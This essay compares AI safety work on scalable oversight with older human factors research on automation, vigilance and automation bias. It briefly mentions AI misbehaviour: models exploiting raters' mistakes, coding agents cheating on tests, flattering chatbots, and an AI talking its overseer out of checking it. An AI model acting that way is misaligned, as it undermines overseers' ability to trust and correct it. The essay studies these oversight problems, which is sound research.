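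Other people noticed that AI safety had little contact with other fields. In *Talk: Key Issues In Near-Term AI Safety Research*, given at the Foresight Institute in 2020, the speaker said that AI safety researchers usually knew the related work in computer science and machine learning, but that many did not know about the larger and older community of engineers who test and assure safety-critical systems. In a LessWrong discussion of *Cognitive science/psychology as a neglected approach to AI safety*, one writer complained that the field called only on "math and computer nerds", while the psychologists who might help did not know they were needed. The field could also miss work in computer science. The 2018 proposal for debate, for example, did not cite about two decades of research on formal argument games, in which programs exchange claims under fixed rules.

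The best-known attempt to draw on other disciplines was Irving and Askell's 2019 paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They assume that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers will have to ask people large numbers of questions and train AI systems on the answers. People answer badly when they are biased, lack the relevant knowledge or can't follow a long calculation. Debate between AI systems might help, because a human judge can sometimes follow an argument they could never have thought of, but it might also amplify a poor judge's biases. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works with judges above some threshold of ability and fails with judges below it, but they did not know which side most people are on.

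The AI systems of 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well. Social scientists could then run the experiments without knowing any machine learning. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with Philip Tetlock's superforecasters, amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals.

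Irving and Askell do not include human factors in their list of disciplines. They admit to a "lack of experience outside of ML" and say the only remedy is to talk to more people. Their list probably reflects the conversations they had already had with social scientists, including Tetlock, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths and the participants in a workshop at Stanford.

The omission of human factors research affected the questions in "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists". The paper does not rule out needing tens of thousands of people to make tens of millions of short judgments, about a thousand each. Yet none of its seven questions for social scientists is whether someone judges the thousandth debate as carefully as the first, which a human factors researcher would probably have asked early on.

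Some researchers did answer the call. Carro and colleagues ran much the kind of experiment that Irving and Askell had wanted, except that by 2026 AI models could play the debaters.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also drew on the 2019 paper for many of the questions in *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda that invites outside help. For example, AISI asks whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, whether discussion or extra time improves ratings, and whether raters tend to ignore an AI assistant or follow it "slavishly".

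Another part of the agenda covers run-time oversight. If an automatic filter flags a suspicious action by an AI agent, AISI expects that a human auditor will have to confirm any costly response. The auditor may see a stream of data that is nearly all harmless, "making sustained attention difficult if the task is to catch rare failures". Mackworth's radar observers had the same difficulty. The agenda names cognitive science as a discipline, but mentions neither vigilance research nor human factors.

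This counts against the idea that AI researchers will find the older work as soon as their problem resembles it. It seems more likely that people invite the disciplines they already know, and that later agendas repeat the same list. The harm may be small in this case, because psychologists study vigilance, so a cognitive scientist who answers the call may well know about Mackworth. A web page also has less room for references than a paper.

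Differences in method may also keep the fields apart. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers reported less collaboration across disciplines, and were less enthusiastic about research with human subjects, than researchers who study AI's social effects or governance. When a risk was serious and already present, researchers on social effects rated research with human subjects 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated benchmarks. The estimate was 0.32 points lower for technical researchers and 0.33 points lower for future risks. Subtracting both leaves technical researchers with an estimated preference for human-subject research of only 0.09 points when the risk is serious but in the future, such as human extinction, which is the kind of risk that motivates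 many of them.

That may be why they run few experiments on people, but it is a weaker explanation for not reading them. Respondents rated lack of time, funding and participants as the biggest obstacles. One interviewee had to give up a study that would have cost $300,000, and another put the cost of a computational paper below $1,000, but citing an experiment that someone else finished in 1993 costs almost nothing. The survey asked about human research in general. About 71 percent of the respondents worked in academia, so the results may not apply to the company researchers who wrote many of the early oversight papers.

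### Different words

A literature is hard to search for without knowing its vocabulary. AISI describes the vigilance problem without using the word "vigilance", and someone who worries that people trust a model's summaries too much may not think to search for "automation bias".

Even a shared term can mean different things in different fields. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three sources. In aviation, the human is there to prevent accidental harm; in the literature on autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to provide data from which the system learns. A researcher looking up the phrase in its machine learning sense could easily pass over a paper about pilots.

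One technical researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed suggested that HCI work would appeal more to AI safety researchers if its wording and stated motivation changed. If so, some of the separation comes from how HCI work is presented.

There is little evidence that differences in vocabulary cause the lack of citation. Two groups that never meet will develop different words anyway, so the vocabulary could be a result of the separation. Language models may make it possible to test this, because a researcher can now describe a problem to one and ask what other fields call it. If vocabulary is the main obstacle, citations of automation research should rise in all kinds of oversight work, including work on training. If it matters more that the two fields study different problems, citations should rise mainly in work on deployed agents.

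### Doubts about lessons from engineering

Some AI safety researchers know about safety engineering and doubt that it will help. In 2021 Joshua Achiam, now at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that rejecting other fields' safety practices wholesale was "one of the dumbest mistakes" that otherwise very smart people had ever made.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is a reply from one of the people he had in mind, an alignment researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm. Colleagues there built devices such as missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's corona. They knew exactly what each device had to do and under what conditions. They could predict its performance from a detailed understanding of its parts, and they tested those predictions repeatedly. The author contrasts this with an imagined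 AI system that founds and runs a company as successfully as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification for a cloud computing business in 1994, because the idea did not exist yet.

The author still thinks AI developers need such rigour. The sensor had to work the first time it reached the corona, and an AI system that could take power from people would also have to behave well the first time it had the chance. In the author's view, engineers' methods are the bare minimum for that situation, and nobody knows how to apply them to it. One commenter thought developers could at least make AI systems highly reliable at narrow tasks. The author compared this to testing a car only on a warm, dry indoor track when people will eventually drive it fast in cold rain.

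This is a serious argument about specifying and testing machines, but it gives little reason to ignore research on people. However capable the AI system becomes, its overseer will still get tired and forget unused skills. Irving and Askell made a similar point in defence of their own experiments: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." The size of an effect may not carry over from earlier automation, though, and findings that depend on the machine being passive, as an autopilot is, may not apply to an AI system that could try to talk its overseer out of checking it.

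If such doubts explained the missing citations, we would expect papers to mention human factors research and say why it doesn't apply. Amodei and colleagues did this with formal verification. They don't mention human factors, which suggests they had not considered it.

AI safety researchers have not rejected safety engineering as a whole, either. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that people increasingly think of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. *Safety Engineering*, a chapter in Hendrycks's textbook on AI, draws general lessons from aeroplanes and nuclear power plants. *Engineering a Safer World*, based on a talk at a technical AI safety conference in 2026, takes up the engineer Nancy Leveson's principle that safety is a property of a whole system. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby brought lessons from aircraft flight control to an AISI conference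 in Berkeley. But these contacts are mostly with people who assess risks and assure systems, and they do not necessarily lead to the psychologists who study operators.

Safety engineers have neglected AI in turn. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, a 2024 post to a system safety mailing list, an engineer wrote that of the colleagues they knew who were working on a standard involving AI, perhaps one or two had any experience with AI when the work began. The engineer compared this to telling people how to build compilers without understanding how to parse a formal language. An AI researcher who had met only engineers like these would have some reason not to ask the profession for help.

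### Influence by way of HCI

Human factors research may also have shaped oversight work through human-computer interaction (HCI), without being cited directly. The main HCI conference is formally called the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, and Irving and Askell took their idea of replacing machines with people partly from a paper in its 1983 proceedings. Jain and colleagues cite two classic works on automation as if they belonged to HCI. So ideas from human factors can reach oversight work through HCI, but few may do so, because HCI itself is poorly connected to alignment research.

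In a 2024 post on a statistics blog, a computer scientist who signs herself Jessica described HCI researchers' frustration at watching others reinvent their work. She thought the best thing they could offer was a habit of designing everything around users' needs. Applying this fully would mean rethinking AI models from the ground up, and most machine learning researchers don't think they need that kind of help. They also have little incentive to start a slow collaboration while their field is moving so fast. For narrower problems, such as how to ask people which of two answers is better, she suspected that psychophysics or decision science had more to offer, and that machine learning researchers could probably manage without HCI. She thought it was up to the outsiders to learn enough machine learning to show that they have something useful to add.

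A commenter answered that a typical alignment researcher sees the user interface as one of many places where an advanced AI system could fail, and worries more about the others. Jessica replied that HCI covers far more than the interface. If alignment researchers think HCI is only the study of interfaces, they may well have a similarly narrow view of human factors, as the study of cockpit dials.

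Someone could look for the hidden influence by taking the HCI papers that oversight researchers cite and counting how many cite automation research. Nobody appears to have done this. Even a high count would only show that influence was possible, since an AI researcher may cite an HCI paper for a finding that doesn't draw on automation research.

### Is the gap justified?

Researchers can't cite every neighbouring field, and there are reasonable grounds for leaving out automation research. Bainbridge does not discuss models that learn from their raters' mistakes. An author with half a page for related work might reasonably choose studies of people judging arguments over studies of students watching gauges. Research on people can also be poor. A policy manager whom Bo and colleagues interviewed called existing trials of people working with AI "really methodologically poorly designed".

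This defence works for papers about algorithms and proofs, but much less well for papers about how overseers behave or what would help them, because the older experiments could change the design of the new ones. Anyone who takes up AISI's questions about auditors should know what Mackworth found about rest breaks and feedback, and what Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found about competing work.

Separate origins is the best supported of the five explanations. People on both sides describe researchers who didn't know about each other's work, and the early papers don't mention human factors, even to argue against it. The difference in problems probably contributed too, although AISI's agenda shows that working on a similar problem doesn't always lead researchers to the older literature. The vocabularies differ, and some alignment researchers doubt that engineering methods will carry over, but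 the idea that either discouraged citation is conjecture. The extent of HCI's hidden influence is also a guess. It would help to ask the early oversight researchers whether they had heard of Bainbridge when they wrote their papers.

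## Would the oversight problem have been found without AI safety researchers?

Other people might have found the oversight problem without the early oversight researchers, whether or not those researchers had heard of Bainbridge. If human factors researchers had already found it, or if engineers would have done so a year or two later, the people who named it in 2016 deserve less credit. And if engineers reliably notice such problems as they arise, there is less need for people who look for dangers in machines that nobody has built yet.

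A LessWrong post, *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, suggests that a discovery probably made little difference if someone else would have made it soon afterwards. Taken literally, this rule gives strange results. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, so we would still have it if either one had not, and *Shapley values* (2019) points out that each man's impact then comes to zero. The essay instead recommends the Shapley value, which divides credit by averaging what each person adds across every possible order of arrival. Newton gets half the credit, because he adds all of calculus if he comes first and nothing if he comes second.

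Suppose, with invented numbers, that human factors researchers alone would have found 40 percent of the oversight problem, and AI safety researchers alone would have found all of it. Without the AI safety researchers, we would have missed 60 percent of the problem, and without the human factors researchers, we would have missed nothing. The Shapley value averages what each group would have found alone and what it would have added to the other group's findings. It gives AI safety researchers 80 percent of the credit (the average of 100 and 60) and human factors researchers 20 percent (the average of 40 and 0). Both methods depend on how much of the problem other people would have found.

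### Merton on multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that cases like Newton and Leibniz were normal, and that discoveries made only once need a "distinctive explanation" (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014). His *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) argues that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention. In his view, a genius does alone what many less talented scientists would eventually have done between them.

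Merton was careful about the word "inevitable". We know who made a discovery but seldom how many others tried and failed, so we don't know how many people it takes to make a discovery likely. If each person independently has a 5 percent chance of making it within ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99 percent for a hundred people but only 40 percent for ten. A discovery may therefore take a long time if few people are thinking about the problem, even without other obstacles.

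Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's theory on 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced older work, meaning that later papers tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They counted it as a multiple discovery when several papers displaced the same older paper. For example, Church in 1936 and Turing in 1937 each reformulated Gödel's incompleteness theorems differently. The number of discoveries per older paper didn't follow the Poisson distribution that Merton's model predicts, because a few older papers had far more successors than the model predicts. Li and colleagues still concluded that breakthroughs tend to come in multiples, as Merton had claimed.

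Their method can find multiples only among papers that build on the same earlier work. Bainbridge's paper and the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues don't appear to do so, so the method would treat them as unrelated however similar their ideas were. A collection of discoveries also leaves out those nobody has made yet, which would be the best evidence against the idea that discoveries are inevitable.

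The main criticism of Merton's account is that discoveries counted as the same often differ in content. Thomas Kuhn described the conservation of energy as a simultaneous discovery by several scientists between the mid-1820s and the mid-1850s. Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, object that they did not all discover the same thing. In 1824 Sadi Carnot wrote that a steam engine does work by moving heat from a hot body to a cold one without using any of it up. In the 1840s James Joule argued that heat and work turn into each other, and measured the conversion rate. Historians can count both men as contributors to the modern principle, but their claims contradict each other. The discoverers may not have been very independent either. *Kuhn Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper that expands Kuhn's list from 12 pioneers to 20, reports that nearly all of them had contact with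 some of the others or knew of their work.

The same criticism applies to oversight. Bainbridge's operators and today's raters both judge a machine that decides better than they do, but only the raters' mistakes affect what the machine learns. When the economist Don Patinkin assessed writers who had supposedly anticipated Keynes, he asked whether the idea was the central message of their work. Bainbridge's paper would fail this strict test, because the argument closest to the modern definition takes up only a few sentences. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* criticises Patinkin's test for neglecting the sociology of knowledge. The test is certainly a poor guide to what later readers could have learned, since they can use an idea that its author mentioned only in passing.

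### Four steps in finding a problem

Finding a problem involves noticing a failure, explaining it, stating it so that others can work on it, and getting them to work on it. Different people may take different steps. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, recounts that William Crookes saw photographic plates fog near his cathode-ray tubes, decided the equipment was defective and sent it back to the manufacturer. Two other men made pictures much like X-ray photographs six years before Röntgen and filed them away. In 1895, Röntgen investigated what he saw and got the credit.

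| Step | Human factors research | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | 1940s: radar observers miss signals; 1980: Wiener and Curry describe accidents involving automation | 2016: a prediction about an imaginary robot; 2024: a flawed attempt to measure the effect with human evaluators |
| Explaining it | 1983: Bainbridge's ironies; 1993 onwards: experiments on attention and competing work | 2016: good checks cost too much; 2018 onwards: judges may be less able than the system |
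| Stating it so that others can work on it | 1980: Wiener and Curry's list of open questions; 1997: definitions of misuse and disuse | 2016: a name and suggested experiments; 2022: the sandwiching design |
| Getting it worked on | 1990s onwards: regular experiments in simulators | 2018 onwards: debate and recursive reward modelling |

Human factors researchers were ahead of AI safety researchers at every step on run-time oversight, usually by decades. The earliest entries on training-time oversight are by AI safety researchers, although Norbert Wiener had seen part of the problem in 1960.

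Another difference is that human factors researchers began with missed submarines and crashed aircraft and then looked for the causes, while AI safety researchers began with an explanation and looked for the failure later. The second approach is riskier, because the failure may turn out to be rare or easy to fix, but it is the only way to find a problem before it does any damage.

### Was recognition enough?

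By November 2016, about 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry's, according to *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2018). Despite this recognition, Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, concluded that the ironies remained unresolved.

His most striking evidence is three accidents over about thirty years in which airline crews relied on an autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, and failed to monitor the speed themselves. In 1984 a DC-10 landed 30 knots too fast in New York and ran off the runway. In 2009 a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam slowed to 107 knots instead of the selected 144 and crashed, killing nine people. In 2013 a Boeing 777 struck the edge of the runway at San Francisco about 20 knots too slow, and three people died.

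Identical errors are unusual in aviation, because airlines and regulators around the world read accident reports. Strauch blames the repetition partly on the cost of training. The US Federal Aviation Administration reviewed cockpit automation in 1996 and again in 2013, when it found that pilots often taught themselves to use the automation during ordinary flights. The airline in the 2013 crash discouraged its pilots from flying by hand even occasionally, thirty years after Bainbridge recommended regular practice.

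Strauch also describes a pipeline that broke near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Controllers in Edmonton misread the alarms for more than 17 hours and twice restarted the pumps, which pushed more oil out through the break. They called in supervisors, who could not work out the cause either. Bainbridge had warned that a supervisor who was out of practice would be little help.

Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, had reached a similar conclusion from case studies in three domains that depend heavily on technology. They found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies persisted, and that cloud computing had added new ones. Computing power had become so cheap that developers could bypass their company's procedures, and the resulting systems could be less dependable.

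Neither Strauch nor Baxter and colleagues measured how often such failures occur, and a writer who looks for examples of a persistent problem will usually find some. Strauch also reports that accidents became much rarer. The United States had two or three major air transport accidents a year around 1983, but when he wrote, its most recent fatal commercial jet accident was still the San Francisco crash. He credits better equipment, procedures, safety oversight and training, among other things. Bainbridge and her colleagues may have contributed to some of those improvements, so recognizing the problem may have helped without being enough to solve it.

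AI safety researchers may deserve credit for getting people to work on overseeing AI, even where someone else had described the difficulty first. Merton similarly argued that a published scientific idea can go unnoticed until someone discovers it again, so the later discovery is useful even though it repeats the earlier one. Bainbridge's paper was famous, but apparently not among people training AI models.

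### Would engineers have found it anyway?

People outside AI safety would very probably have found the run-time problem. Approving an AI agent's actions became a common job only in 2025, and *Ironies of Agentic AI* applied Bainbridge's paper to such agents in March of that year. Friedrichsen's *AI and the ironies of automation* also starts from Bainbridge. In January 2020, even before agents, a blogger who summarises computing research recommended her paper to his readers and called its lessons just as relevant as in 1983. These few examples don't show how quickly the idea would have spread, but a programmer who has approved fifty requests in a session hardly needs a paper to suspect that people stop reading them.

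Engineers would probably have noticed some of the training-time problem too, because customers complain about coding agents that cheat on tests, and some will complain about a chatbot that flatters them. Much of the theory was also available outside AI safety, in warnings by Norbert Wiener and Charles Goodhart. In Merton's terms, the knowledge had accumulated, and many investigators would have paid attention once companies were selling models trained on human judgments.

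The opposing argument is that the most serious errors are hidden from the people who would have to notice them. In the earlier example of two policies, the less accurate one won more approval, so an engineer who tracks only approval will think the model has improved. To suspect otherwise, the engineer needs a separate measure of accuracy or some reason to doubt the raters. Engineers had little reason to doubt raters who only had to say whether a photograph showed a cat. AI safety researchers had a reason in 2016 because they were already thinking about systems more capable than their judges, though few such systems existed then.

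Human factors researchers might have found the problem instead, but there is little sign that they would have. Endsley's 2023 paper on machine learning is mainly about run-time oversight, but this is only weak evidence that her field would have missed the problem, because she wasn't trying to explain how training goes wrong.

The question is also hard to answer because Amodei, Leike and others who worked on scalable oversight had helped to develop training on human comparisons in 2017. Without AI safety researchers, companies might have adopted that method later, and the training-time problem would then have arisen later, along with the chance to notice it.

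The most useful evidence would be an early statement of the training-time problem by someone outside AI safety. People who trained recommendation systems on users' clicks, or paid online workers to label data, had reason to think about it before 2016. If one of them wrote that a system would learn to exploit its judges' mistakes, it would be hard to argue that only people worried about very capable systems could have seen the problem. A thorough search that found nothing would support that view, though less strongly, since companies don't publish everything their engineers notice.

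Statements of the problem made after 2016 are harder to interpret because the people who made them may have got the idea from AI safety research. Researchers could look at companies that trained models on human ratings, and compare when those with and without safety staff began checking the ratings against an independent measure of accuracy. If the companies without safety staff did so just as early, and for their own reasons, engineers probably would have found the problem without AI safety researchers. Whoever judges the statements should not see the names or dates, and should ask whether each one describes a system that learns from its overseers' mistakes or only overseers who make mistakes. Otherwise they might count two different ideas as the same discovery, as people have done with Carnot and Joule.

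On present evidence, the run-time problem would have been found at about the same time without AI safety researchers. The training-time problem might have been found several years later without them, but nobody has the evidence to say how many.

### What two separate literatures can miss

Two fields can also each publish part of a discovery without anyone combining the parts. The information scientist Don Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". His best-known example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. One set of medical articles described how fish oil affects the blood and circulation, and another described what was wrong with the circulation of Raynaud's patients. Neither set cited the other. In 1986 Swanson put their findings together and proposed that fish oil might help these patients, which nobody had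 suggested before.

Swanson (1989) reported in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* that a controlled trial supported his hypothesis about fish oil. In the trial, described in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew who got which. They concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold and delay the narrowing of blood vessels. The trial was small, but Swanson had found a treatment worth testing by reading what other people had published.

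The closest equivalent in oversight research is a feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues described in 2026. Hurried overseers approve fluent answers, and training then produces more of them. By 1999 human factors researchers had shown that people often follow an automated aid without checking it, and by 2018 AI safety researchers had explained that training on human judgments rewards whatever gets past the judges. Someone who had read both literatures could have described the loop about eight years earlier. Unlike Swanson's hypothesis, the loop still hasn't been properly tested.

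AI safety researchers could also have made earlier use of Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 1999 finding that students caught 59 percent of the events their aid failed to flag, against 97 percent without an aid. Suppose an AI critic flags a share c of the flaws in some answers, and people accept all its valid objections but find the remaining flaws only as often as the students with the aid did. If the flagged and unflagged flaws are equally hard to spot, the critic helps only when

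c + (1 − c) × 0.59 > 0.97,

so it has to flag about 93 percent of the flaws. The requirement is much lower when people are poor judges to begin with. If they find 30 percent of flaws on their own and 18 percent of those the critic misses, it needs to flag only about 15 percent. When researchers built critics in 2022, this would have told them to measure how often people find the flaws a critic misses, and to expect the least benefit on tasks that people already do well.

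Human factors researchers, in turn, could have used the argument that a system trained on people's verdicts will change in response to the errors those people miss. They usually assume that an aid stays the same when they measure how often people catch its errors. Suppose a hospital retrains an aid for reading X-rays on the reports its doctors have signed. Fractures that the doctors overlooked enter the training data as healthy bones, so the next version of the aid is more likely to miss fractures of that kind. Researchers who tested the doctors only before the retraining would overestimate how often the doctors will catch the new version's errors.
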